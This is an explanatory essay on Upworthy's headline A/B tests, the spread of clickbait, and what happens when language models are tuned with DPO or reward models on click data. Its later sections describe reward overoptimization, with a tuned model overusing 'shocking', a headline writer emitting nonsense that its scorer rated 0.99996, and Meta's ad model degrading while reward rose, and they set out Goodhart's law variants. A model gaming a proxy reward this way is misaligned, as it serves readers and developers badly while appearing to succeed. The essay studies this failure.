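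Take the finding by Gligorić and colleagues that a headline with "I" or "my" beats one without such words 56% of the time. Suppose that a share *p* of all drafts use these words and that editors always test two random drafts. The share among winners is then

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.56$$

If 10% of drafts use "I" or "my", 11.1% of winners do. If writers ignore the results, 10% of the next drafts will use those words again, and the published share will stay at 11.1% however long testing continues. But if writers model all their new drafts on past winners, each batch will start with the previous winners' share, which will pass 50% after 19 rounds if the 56% advantage holds.

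So the tiny effects of single words could still transform a style, but only if writers reuse the features of winning headlines in new ones. Writers do try to learn from tests in this way. The animal site The Dodo found that "An Epic Battle Between Acrobatic Dogs and a Gardening House" got twice as many clicks from Facebook, and twice as many shares, as the same headline without "Epic". Digiday's *How A/B testing became publishers’ go-to traffic builder* presents this as something the site had learned about the word. If it rested on one test, the doubling was probably partly luck, and adding "epic" to other headlines would probably bring a smaller gain.

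The same thing happens when publishers copy each other's winning headlines. An imitator usually sees only the headlines that became famous, not the similar ones that failed.

Facebook's ranking could amplify a clickable headline's advantage even if writers learned nothing from the tests. El-Arini and Tang explain that posts with many clicks appeared higher in the news feed and reached more people. A headline that Upworthy had chosen for clicks on its own site was likely to do well on Facebook too. CJR, a journalism magazine, thought that careful testing alone couldn't explain Upworthy's success and that Facebook must have helped, deliberately or accidentally.

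The archive contains direct evidence about only one of these four causes, selection among drafts. Researchers can compare the wording of each test's winner with that of its rivals. They can also compare the tested packages with the 78,232 that were never in a real test, which would show the editors' own preferences before any reader had clicked.

The archive dates every package, so it could give indirect evidence of whether writers learned from test results. If a feature won often in one month and became more common in the next month's drafts, that would suggest they did, though they might also have been following a new editor or copying a rival. No published study appears to have measured such a trend within the archive. Upworthy launched in March 2012, but the first recorded test dates from January 2013, and the house style may already have existed by then.

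Imitation and amplification are beyond the archive's reach. It covers one publisher, and all the tests ran on that publisher's own site.

### A simulation in which winners have descendants

Ottaviani and colleagues simulated what happens when each winning headline becomes the model for the next one. Their artificial social network has 500 people, a few with many connections and most with few. A headline is a set of seven features of wording, picked at random. Each feature changes the chance of a click by a fixed amount, which the team estimated from the archive's exploratory tests. All 500 people react the same way, and anyone who clicks may pass the headline to their neighbors.

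Each round begins with half the people seeing headline A and half seeing headline B. In the version with A/B testing, B replaces A if the clicks imply a probability above 95% that B is better. Otherwise A stays. The program then makes a new rival by randomly changing three of the surviving headline's seven features. In the comparison version, one headline also survives and gets a modified rival, but no tester chooses it by click rate. The team ran each version 100 times, with about 100 rounds per run.

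Testing made the headlines that spread more alike, as a few successful features crowded out the others. Ottaviani and colleagues call this result preliminary.

It also follows quite directly from the model's design. Every rival inherits four features from the current winner, the same features always work, and nobody gets bored. But Upworthy's writers started each story with new drafts and could ignore the last winner. The simulation shows that one tester's choices can make a whole network's content more uniform even when the people in it don't differ in taste. It can't show how much Upworthy's writers copied their winners. It also treats every click as a possible share, so it has no readers who click and feel cheated.

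### What happened to headlines elsewhere

Headlines at other publishers became more like Upworthy's. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analyzed about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia, and covered roughly two decades. The rest came from news sites in 20 countries and dated from 2010 onward.

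Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word per year, which would add five words in 20 years. They also became more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun, or a word such as "why" or "what". About half of New York Times headlines in 2000 were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but that format became less common. Headlines also became more negative and less positive, while the titles of scientific preprints, a comparison group, showed the opposite trend.

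The changes were similar at publishers of higher and lower journalistic quality, and across sections of the New York Times, so they don't seem to come from a few tabloids or from a shift toward more sensational subjects. But negative headlines increased more at right-leaning outlets than at others.

Nickl and colleagues think publishers were adapting to competition for attention online, but they call any explanation of the mechanism speculative. They didn't compare publishers that tested headlines with publishers that didn't. They also fit one straight line through all the years, so their regressions can't show whether the change sped up once testing became common.

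The longer headlines have other good explanations. A website has more room than a printed page, and New York Times articles grew longer as well. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists lengthened headlines when rewriting them for online readers, although this did not affect click rates. Those journalists evidently had an idea of how an online headline should look that didn't depend on getting more clicks.

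The rise in negativity is even harder to attribute to testing. Negative words raised clicks at Upworthy but showed no average effect in pooled tests from 398 news platforms. If most publishers had followed their own test results, they would have had no general reason to become more negative. Some may have copied a style that worked for another publisher's readers, or the news may have become grimmer.

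Testing at Upworthy probably favored parts of the clickbait style, since vaguer wording helped there more often than it hurt. Other publishers likely imitated the result, because some said so. USA Today, for example, told Digiday that Upworthy had been a starting point for its viral sports site. But nobody has shown how much of the wider shift toward clickbait came from testing, and some of it would probably have happened anyway.

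### Did readers get tired of it?

If readers grow bored with a style, its advantage should shrink as more headlines use it. In the example above, the 56% would fall back toward 50%, and the words "I" and "my" would stop spreading.

Parikh and colleagues found that differences between groups of Upworthy headlines changed from month to month, but this is weak evidence that readers grew bored with particular styles. Their main method assumes that time affects all kinds of headline through one shared factor, and that assumption would be violated if one style became less effective while others did not.

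The best-known figures come from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks online content. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* reports that people shared the top information-withholding headlines on Facebook millions of times before Facebook changed its ranking in 2017. Afterwards, only two such posts passed 200,000 shares. But Facebook was deliberately showing these headlines to fewer people, so shares could have fallen even if those who still saw them were just as interested.

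An analyst could check whether readers grew bored with a headline feature, such as withheld names, by estimating its effect separately for early and late tests. Random assignment would make each estimate fairly trustworthy, whatever Facebook was doing at the time. But the months of faulty randomization include the whole peak of Upworthy's popularity. The analyst would have to compare tests from the site's early growth with tests from its decline, and the audience had probably changed in between.

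### What a click leaves out

Readers click before they have seen the story, so how much a click reveals about what they want depends on how much the headline tells them. Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) illustrates this with cat pictures. Readers who don't care for cat pictures can skip a headline that mentions them, but if the headline hides them, those readers can't make that choice until after they click.

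KPBS reports that Upworthy's chief executive, Eli Pariser, admitted that one of the site's headlines was misleading. The headline described a man's first four sentences as interesting, then added, "The 5th blew my mind." The video was about the American health care system. Pariser rated the headline two out of ten.

Facebook had some evidence that people dislike clickbait headlines even though they click on them. In an initial survey that El-Arini and Tang describe, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article 80% of the time. They don't give the number of people surveyed or the exact question, so it is hard to know how much weight this figure deserves. Fortune (2016) asked whether Facebook should go by what people do or by what they say they want, but the two agree when someone clicks a link and comes straight back.

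The next table uses invented numbers to show how ranking headlines by clicks can differ from ranking them by their value to readers. Each headline goes to 10,000 people. Readers who are glad they clicked stay for three minutes, and the last two columns give total attention if disappointed readers leave after 30 or 90 seconds.

| Headline | Clicks | Glad | Disappointed | Minutes if they leave after 30 seconds | Minutes if they leave after 90 seconds |
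|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 120 | 100 | 20 | 310 | 330 |
| Vague | 180 | 80 | 100 | 290 | 390 |
| Clear and lively | 160 | 130 | 30 | 405 | 435 |

The vague headline gets the most clicks but pleases the fewest people. An editor can safely choose by clicks between the plain and lively drafts, but not when the test also includes the vague one.

Measuring attention helps in this example, though not always. The vague headline comes last if disappointed readers leave after 30 seconds, but if they stay for 90, it beats the plain one again because it brings in so many more people. A headline that promises something amazing in the fifth sentence also gives viewers a reason to stay until then.

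Upworthy's own measure had this weakness, because attention minutes were a total for all visitors. Upworthy's *Implementing Attention Minutes, Part 1* (2014) explains how the software counted them. Time counted if the page was in the active window and the reader had recently clicked, scrolled or moved the mouse (within the last five seconds, in the example code). Time also counted whenever a video was playing, even in a tab that nobody was looking at. If somebody read a long paragraph without touching the mouse, their time would stop counting after five seconds.

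It was still a better measure than Upworthy's alternatives. Google Analytics once put the average visit to the site at 21 minutes, a figure Upworthy itself did not believe. The company accepted that it might lose some visitors and page views because of the new measure.

Facebook's other signal was how many people liked, commented on or shared a story compared with how many clicked. Its engineers said that many clickbait stories drew few shares, but that doesn't fit Upworthy well at its peak. In November 2013, Upworthy got 17 million Facebook reactions, about one for every five visitors. Some came from people who never opened the story, and people can share a story because the headline makes them look kind. Even so, most readers probably didn't feel cheated.

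### Does clickbait damage trust?

The most careful experiment on this question found no harm, though it showed people only a little clickbait. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* describes two versions of it. One used 1,663 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. For the other, the researchers wanted people who do click on clickbait, so they recruited through a deliberately eye-catching Facebook advertisement, and 1,232 of those recruits completed the survey.

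Most participants read the same CNN Money story about a jobs report under one of four headlines. One plain headline was "Trump economic policies working", and its clickbait version was "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!". Another group read a sports story. Everyone then rated both parties and the media, and answered three factual questions about the jobs report.

The researchers had predicted that clickbait would increase hostility between the parties, reduce trust in online news and help people remember the facts. They found no evidence for any of these effects in either group.

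This result is evidence against the claim that one silly headline makes readers distrust the news. But participants saw only one headline, while a regular Facebook user in 2013 might have seen several clickbait headlines a day for months. The clickbait headlines in the experiment also appealed to partisan feeling and didn't withhold information. Readers could tell that the story was about the economy, so the experiment couldn't measure the disappointment of clicking on a mysterious headline and finding a trivial story.

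Other evidence is mixed. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017) cites earlier work in which clickbait headlines drew more negative reactions than other headlines. It also cites an industry study suggesting that clickbait can raise engagement for a while, but readers return only if the article delivers what the headline promised. The Engaging News Project found that question headlines made people think less of the headline and expect less of the story. Headlines that refer to something the reader will learn only later, a style closer to Upworthy's, did not change reactions compared with traditional headlines.

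### When clicks and readers agree

Clicks and readers' opinions often agree. People say they dislike question headlines, and in the archive these headlines also drew fewer clicks than the alternatives, so an editor seeking clicks would have had reason to drop them.

Defenders of testing can also argue that a good headline helps readers find a story they will value. When an important story has a dull headline, some people who would have been glad to read it miss it, and their loss doesn't show up in any measure of disappointment. Upworthy's founders defended the whole company this way. If a livelier headline brings a million more people to a video about health care and most of them are glad they watched, the headline has helped them.

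Some evidence suggests that clearer presentation can also raise clicks. El-Arini and Tang report that links in Facebook's standard format, which shows a headline and the beginning of the article, got twice as many clicks as links in photo captions. The standard format is also easier to tap on a phone, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference. More concrete wording raised clicks in Upworthy's vaguest tests, and simpler headlines did slightly better at the Washington Post. The Dodo's "epic" headline still made it clear that readers would see acrobatic dogs, and it raised shares as much as clicks.

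Editors can make this agreement more likely by rejecting misleading drafts before any reader sees them. Upworthy hired Amy O'Leary after its traffic fell. When a headline promised that a story would make people cry, she always asked the writer whether they had actually cried at their desk.

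## What happens when a language model is trained on headline test results?

Upworthy's writers could decide for each story whether to copy the features of past winners, but training a language model on the test results changes its word probabilities in every headline it writes afterwards. At Yale, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) tuned a model on Upworthy's tests for *Why it Works*, and it drifted into clickbait. After ordinary tuning, "shocking" appeared in 43.7% of its headlines, up from 0.7%, according to a later abstract of the study, *From What Works to Why It Works*. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary.

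This happens mostly because the training method turns a word's small advantage into regular use of that word, even though single words had tiny effects on Upworthy's readers.

### From a test to preference pairs

A developer first turns each headline test into preference pairs for training. Each pair consists of two headlines for the same story, one with a higher click rate than the other, along with a prompt that asks for a headline. A test with two headlines gives one pair, and a test with four gives six. The archive has no article texts, so the Yale team collected them from the web (Sudhir 2026, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*).

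The fracking test would give three pairs. The Yoko Ono headline would be preferred in two of them, and "Un-Fracked" would be preferred to the water-supply headline in the third, on the basis of four clicks. Chance can also affect several pairs from the same test at once. If one of four headlines came first by chance, the same chance decided three of the six pairs.

Wang and colleagues used 23,437 headlines, less than a third of the 77,245 that Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, counted in the tests that varied only the headline. Some of the articles may no longer have been online.

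### The formula behind direct preference optimization

The older way to learn from preference pairs has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each text *y* written for a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The model assumes that the preferred text *y*_w beats the rejected text *y*_l with probability

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

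Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.24 gives 56%. In the second stage, the developer tunes the language model π to write texts with high scores, but charges it for moving away from the original model π_ref. The tuned model should maximize

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the texts that the tuned model writes. It is zero if tuning changed nothing. The rise of "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7% implies a divergence of at least 1.5, whatever else changed. β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small β lets the model move far from π_ref for a small gain in score.

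This trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies the original probability of each text by a factor that grows with the text's score. *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this solution to skip the reward model. One can solve the last equation for *r*, which expresses the score through the two models' probabilities, and put the result into the first formula. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both headlines of a story, so it cancels. Training then minimizes, on average over all pairs,

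$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, compared with the original model.

The loss depends only on that gap, so it can fall while both headlines become less probable, as long as the loser's probability drops faster. Researchers call this log-likelihood displacement, and *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports it for DPO training on real instruction-following data. The lost probability moves to other outputs, which can include headlines that no reader judged.

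### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Suppose that headlines with some feature win a share *q* of their pairs against headlines that are otherwise similar. Their lead in score is then ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). By the exact solution, tuning multiplies the odds that a headline has the feature by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The odds are the share of headlines with the feature divided by the share without it.

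| Share of pairs won | Odds multiply by, at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 56% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 62% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 134 |

At β = 1, the tuned model favors the feature about as strongly as readers did. At β = 0.1, which Loghmani used, a slight preference among readers becomes a strong one in the model. In the earlier example, headlines with "I" or "my" won 56% of the time, and writers who copied every batch of winners needed 19 rounds to raise the share of such headlines from 10% to above 50%. One tuning run at β = 0.1 would raise it from 10% to about 55%.

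The odds of "shocking" in the Yale experiment rose about 110-fold. At β = 0.1, the word would need to win only 61.5% of its pairs to cause a rise that large. Wang and colleagues' summaries include neither their β nor the word's record in the tests, so this calculation only illustrates what the method can do. The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact solution, which real training may not do.

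An experiment by Loghmani allows a rough check of the formula. Answers on Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, score higher when posted on a Monday, probably because more readers are around. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and made preference pairs from the scores. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer was preferred 958 times and rejected 887 times. A small model trained only to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, about one in seven, as expected. After DPO, the share rose to 21.2%. The formula predicts 26%, which is too high but right in direction and rough size.

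The greeting had nothing to do with the quality of the answers. Its lead of 958 to 887 is only 1.65 standard errors from an even split, so it could have been due to chance, but DPO still trained the model to use the greeting habitually.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the narrower vocabulary. If headlines with a few particular features win slightly more often on most stories, tuning multiplies the odds of those features on every story and makes other wordings less likely. Sudhir reports that a model tuned with ordinary DPO used clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as often as before, overused its five most common words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common.

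### What a doubtful pair teaches

Sudhir gives a test about the death penalty as an example of the training data. The headline "\$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" drew 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions. Another headline, which mentioned the execution of innocent people and ended with "But This?", drew 26 clicks from 2,974 impressions. Sudhir describes this as a 38% higher click rate "from framing, not content".

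Seven clicks are weak evidence for that. The gap divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.874-0.630}{\sqrt{0.171^2+0.144^2}} = \frac{0.244}{0.223} = 1.1$$

Two equally good headlines would differ by at least this much about 27% of the time. The 95% interval for the second headline runs from 23% fewer clicks than the first to two and a half times as many. If true click rates vary by about 30% between two headlines for the same story, as estimated earlier, there is about an 80% chance that the second headline is really better, and we should expect about half of its measured lead to be real.

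Even if the lead is real, the pair doesn't show what caused it. The second headline is longer, withholds the surprising fact that the first gives away, and brings in innocent victims. DPO raises the probability of the whole second headline relative to the first, without specifying which of these differences the model should generalize from.

DPO also gives this pair the same label as the clear-cut cartoon test. During training, a pair gets more weight when the current model favors the recorded loser. The weight is 0.12 if the model favors the recorded winner by 2 units in the DPO formula, and 0.88 if it favors the loser by the same amount. This is sensible when the label is right, but it gives a mislabeled pair the most influence when the model correctly favors the other headline.

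The share of wrong labels depends on how the pairs are filtered. If a developer used every pair in the archive, the recorded winner would be the worse headline in roughly 19% of pairs under the normal curve from earlier and 26% under the invented heavy-tailed mixture. Loghmani kept only pairs whose click rates differed at the 5% significance level, which left 41,624. Only about 2% to 4% of those have the wrong winner by the same arithmetic, but the filter discards nearly three quarters of the pairs.

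The summaries of the Yale study give no rule for dropping near-ties. If the team trained the model on Sudhir's example, they can't have required statistical significance at the usual level.

Wrong labels probably didn't cause the overuse of "shocking", though. Random errors pull every word's win rate toward 50%, which weakens the drift according to the formula above. Filtering out pairs that fail a significance test has the opposite effect. A feature that wins 56% of all pairs would win about 62% of the remaining ones, because small advantages show up most clearly where the gap between headlines is large. At β = 0.1, this would raise the multiplier from 11 to over 100. A developer who filters pairs therefore gets more reliable labels but needs a larger β to keep the model from overusing the feature.

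Noise does more harm with rare words. If a word appears in only 20 pairs and makes no difference, the headline containing it will still win 14 or more of them about 6% of the time. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, many will do this well by luck, and there is no way to tell which ones from the training data alone.

### Giving the model reasons

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned which headlines win without learning why. They therefore added to the training a plain-language list of things that make people want to read on, such as a curiosity gap, a protagonist or details that matter to the audience. They call this list the knowledge block, or *K*.

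To find these reasons, the team shows a reasoning model a small batch of preference pairs from the tests and asks why one headline beat the other. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* reports answers such as that concrete details build credibility or that emotional framing creates urgency. An explanation based on a few pairs can easily be wrong, particularly if some headlines won by chance. So the team tries each reason on the whole training set, measures whether headlines written with it get better, and discards the weak reasons.

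Reasons can also overlap or conflict, so a search compares combinations and picks the set that works best. Finally, the team runs DPO again with that set, *K*, in the prompt. The two probabilities in the loss become π(*y*|*x*, *K*) and π_ref(*y*|*x*, *K*), and the rest of the formula stays the same.

According to the abstract, β limits how far the model moves and *K* limits where. The guided model used less clickbait and hyperbole and kept a richer vocabulary, although no reason in the set was included to prevent clickbait, hyperbole or a loss of vocabulary. The team also tried a direct penalty on clickbait, reasons from human experts, reasons a language model gave without seeing the data, and four other programs that generate hypotheses. None of these improved every measure at once.

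The exact solution doesn't predict this success. Adding *K* changes the headlines that the original model starts from, but training should still multiply the odds of a word that wins 61.5% of its pairs by the same factor. The method probably works because a model learns from a limited number of pairs, and many different changes to the model would separate those winners from those losers. Preferring "shocking" everywhere is one of the simplest. If the prompt already mentions protagonists and curiosity gaps, training may strengthen those more easily instead. This would fit the finding that the reasons help most when data are scarce. Sudhir reports much higher engagement scores with just 25% of the tests.

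Sudhir reports "catchiness" scores of only 12% to 25% for the untuned model, and the search for reasons also relied on some measure of headline quality. The slides and abstract don't specify whether a scoring model produced these figures or, if so, which tests it was trained on. If the scoring model and the headline-writing model were trained on the same tests, both would favor words that won those tests by luck. Training the scoring model on separate tests would fix that, but both models would still learn any taste that all of Upworthy's readers shared.

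### What the human judges preferred

A human evaluation avoids this problem. In the later abstract, people preferred the guided model's headlines 38% of the time and the ordinary tuned model's 31.5% of the time (p < 0.001). If the judgments were independent, a gap of that size would require at least about 1,800 of them to reach that p-value. Among people who chose one of the two models, 55% chose the guided one, which is a real but modest advantage.

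ScienceBlog reported a larger lead for the guided model. It said about 150 participants picked the best headline, choosing the guided model's 44% of the time and the ordinary tuned model's and Upworthy's originals around 30% each. The newer figures leave 30.5% for other answers, which would also fit a choice among three headlines.

It isn't clear why the lead shrank from about 14 points to 6.5. A new evaluation, perhaps with a revised model or other headlines, is a more likely explanation than an added "no preference" option. That option would have lowered both models' shares, but the ordinary model's share stayed about the same or rose slightly. The newer figures deserve more weight because they come from the researchers' abstract and include a p-value.

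These people said which headline they liked, and nobody has shown that the guided headlines would get more clicks. Stated preferences and clicks can differ a lot, as they did in Ye and colleagues' student surveys. ScienceBlog reports that participants found the ordinary model's headlines catchy but suspicious, so some may have rejected a headline they would have clicked. That suspicion might matter more than the click to a publisher that wants readers to come back.

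### Earlier headline writers and later ones

The basic problem is older than DPO. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to make Chinese headlines more sensational. They trained a scorer to distinguish popular headlines, which had drawn many comments, from plain ones written by a summarization program. The scorer correctly classified 65% of 100 headlines that people had labeled. They then used its score as the reward for training a model to write headlines.

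When the writing model was optimized only for the score, it produced "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". The scoring model gave this headline 0.99996 out of 1. Its training data contained no such nonsense, so it had not learned to score it low.

Xu and colleagues fixed this by also training the program to imitate human headlines. When the scorer rated a story's human headline as sensational, training mostly copied it, and otherwise relied more on the reward. People then judged 60.8% of the program's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% for the plain summarizer and 57.8% for human headlines, and found them nearly as fluent as the human ones. Sensational style was the goal here, so its spread would not have counted as a failure.

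Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, steer a language model as it writes, without changing the model itself. At each word, one helper model scores how strongly a candidate continuation uses a chosen device, such as a curiosity gap, and another scores how much it resembles clickbait. The program adds the first score to the candidate's log-probability and subtracts the second, each multiplied by an adjustable weight.

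The clickbait scorer was nearly perfect on its test set, but that set was easy because it contrasted Reuters headlines with exaggerated versions written by GPT-4o-mini. The published results are a handful of example headlines, with no click data or human ratings, and some of them don't support the paper's title. With the clickbait penalty switched on, a Reuters headline about a \$450 million contract became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which replaces the sum with an insinuation. For a story about Apple, the headline written with the penalty uses the phrases "Encryption Secrets" and "Behind Closed Doors", while the one written without it mentions only a divide over policy.

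Loghmani is mainly interested in companies that never ran tests and only have records of how each published headline did. Those records mix the effect of the wording with everything else that was going on. To measure how much this hurts a model's predictions, Loghmani trained one model to compare headlines from the same Upworthy test and another on a single random headline from each test. On new pairs with a clear winner, the first scored 0.82 and the second 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the models' outputs follow a bell curve, a score of 0.82 means picking the winner in about 74% of pairs.

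A developer can estimate the effect of the outside influence and subtract it from the reward before tuning, but only if someone has thought of the influence and recorded it. Loghmani tried this in a simulation with sports headlines, where an artificial popularity score favored East Coast teams. Tuning on the raw results made the model name those teams in about 1,190 of 3,000 headlines. After the correction, it named them in about 530, and its headlines did better on the quality the simulation was meant to reward.

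### More clicks on ads and emails

The best evidence that tuning a language model on clicks can raise clicks comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta built to rewrite advertisers' texts. Advertisers had long tried several texts with the same picture and audience, and Meta turned the results into about 7 million preference pairs. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions. At Facebook's click rates of around 3%, texts near that minimum had about 60 clicks, so their measured click rates were as noisy as those of an average Upworthy headline.

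Meta used the two-stage method. Its reward model picked the better of two new texts only 57% of the time. The team then used that reward to tune a small Llama 2 model, with a KL penalty and a length penalty. They added the length penalty because the model had tended to write longer and longer ads.

In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that only imitated good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to 13%, so the gain may be quite small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

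Tuned language models have also written email subject lines that got higher click rates than those by human writers, according to Loghmani's summary of a 2024 study by Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra. The researchers tuned the models on A/B tests of email subject lines.

| Study | What the model learned from | What held it back | How the team judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Headlines with many comments | Imitation of human headlines | 60.8% of headlines judged sensational |
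| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks on ads | KL and length penalties, early stopping | 6.7% higher click rate in a live test |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary tuning | Clicks on headlines | β | "Shocking" in 43.7% of headlines |
| Wang and colleagues, with reasons | Clicks on headlines | β and the list of reasons | Preferred by 38%, against 31.5% |
| Aperstein and colleagues | Artificial clickbait | Clickbait penalty during writing | Examples only |

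As Jiang and colleagues trained their model, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. This is called overoptimization, and the next section discusses it in general. To decide when to stop training, they monitored scores from a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare a small number of texts. In the live test, advertisers saw a version from before the ads got worse.

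AdLlama's task also made a word like "shocking" less likely to become common. AdLlama rewrote text that the advertiser had supplied, and the advertiser could edit or reject each suggestion. Advertisers will probably reject a shocking ad that carries their company's name. The Yale model wrote each headline from an article, and no editor screened the headlines before their words were counted.

The contrast may also arise partly because the two teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted words and found the collapse. Jiang and colleagues report clicks and the number of ads, and leave the variety of ads across the platform for future work. Each advertiser sees a few suggestions for their own product, so thousands could accept the same winning phrase without anyone noticing.

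## When does optimizing harder make the real outcome worse?

As Meta trained AdLlama, the ads eventually got worse while the reward kept rising. Not every error in a score causes this, however hard a developer optimizes. If the error follows a normal curve and is independent of a text's true value, picking the highest-scoring text from a larger set of candidates never lowers the expected true value, though it widens the gap between the chosen text's score and its true value.

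The shrinkage formula shows this for headlines. In the earlier four-headline example, the winner looked 17% better than average but was really 6% better. If we instead picked the best-scoring of 1,000 such headlines, with the same number of readers per headline, it would look 55% better and really be 19% better. The overestimate grows from 11 to 36 points, but the true gain grows in the same proportion. The true gain fell when the readers of four headlines were split among 25 only because each score became noisier.

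The result also holds for some errors that don't follow a normal curve. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any independent error that is log-concave, which roughly means its tails thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. The proof assumes only that true values stay within some fixed range.

### Two kinds of error that cause a decline

Suppose a headline's click score is its substance plus a second quantity, and the two vary independently between drafts, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the second quantity is luck, the headline's value to readers equals its substance. If it is exaggeration, the value is the substance minus 0.4 times the square of the exaggeration, so slight exaggeration barely harms readers but heavy exaggeration harms them a lot. Negative exaggeration means the headline undersells its story,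 which also serves readers badly. The click scores look the same in both cases.

In the earlier example of luck, suppose a fault also gives one text in 1,000 a huge bonus unrelated to its value. The bonuses differ so much in size that the text with the largest one always wins, however good the others are. This is an extreme case of a heavy-tailed error.

The table shows how the top-scoring draft compares, on average, with an average draft. Its lead in score excludes the rare bonuses.

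| Drafts compared | Lead in score | True gain, luck | True gain, exaggeration | True gain, luck and rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.68 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

With four drafts, the kind of error in the score hardly matters. If the error comes from exaggeration, the true gain peaks at about 20 drafts, and the best-scoring of 10,000 drafts is slightly worse than one picked at random. If the error comes from rare bonuses, the gain peaks at about 130 drafts and then disappears, because the top-scoring draft is whichever one got the largest bonus. The gain can't fall below zero in this case, because good and bad drafts alike get bonuses.

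The rise and fall in the exaggeration column depends on the squared harm. If the harm were simply proportional to exaggeration, more selection would either always help or always hurt. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for this case. If the true value *G* and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, then among texts whose score *M* exceeds a high threshold *m*,

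$$\text{average of } G \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The proof assumes that *a* is larger than *b*, which makes the fraction positive, so the true value rises with the threshold. If errors vary more than true values, the fraction can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that in the normal case, the correlation between score and true value among the top texts falls toward zero even while the true value keeps rising. They call this benign, but it means that a warning sign based on correlation, such as the one *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes for legal reasoning models, can appear while optimization is still helping.

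*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why heavy tails matter. If true value and error are both normally distributed, a very high sum of the two usually includes a sizable contribution from each, because a huge contribution from either one is so improbable. If both have heavy tails, nearly all of a very high sum usually comes from just one of them, and this is almost always the error when its tail is the heavier one.

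*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, optimizing harder eventually returns the expected true value to that of a random text. The word "catastrophic" is a little dramatic, since, as one reader of the original post objected, returning to the starting point isn't very bad.

Heavy-tailed errors that depend on the true value can do more damage. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the true value averages 1 and is never negative, and the least valuable texts tend to get the largest errors. With suitable settings, about one text in 10,000 scores above 100, and the true value of those texts averages about 0.0001.

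### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Failures like these are often grouped under Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, but the headline examples here are new.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with headlines |
|---|---|---|
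| Regressional | Selecting for the score also selects for noise | A headline wins because its readers happened to click more |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where score and value are related differently | Mild exaggeration gets a good story noticed, but extreme exaggeration misleads |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing the value | An editor moves one link to the top of the page |
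| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the score | Publishers write headlines to suit Facebook's ranking |

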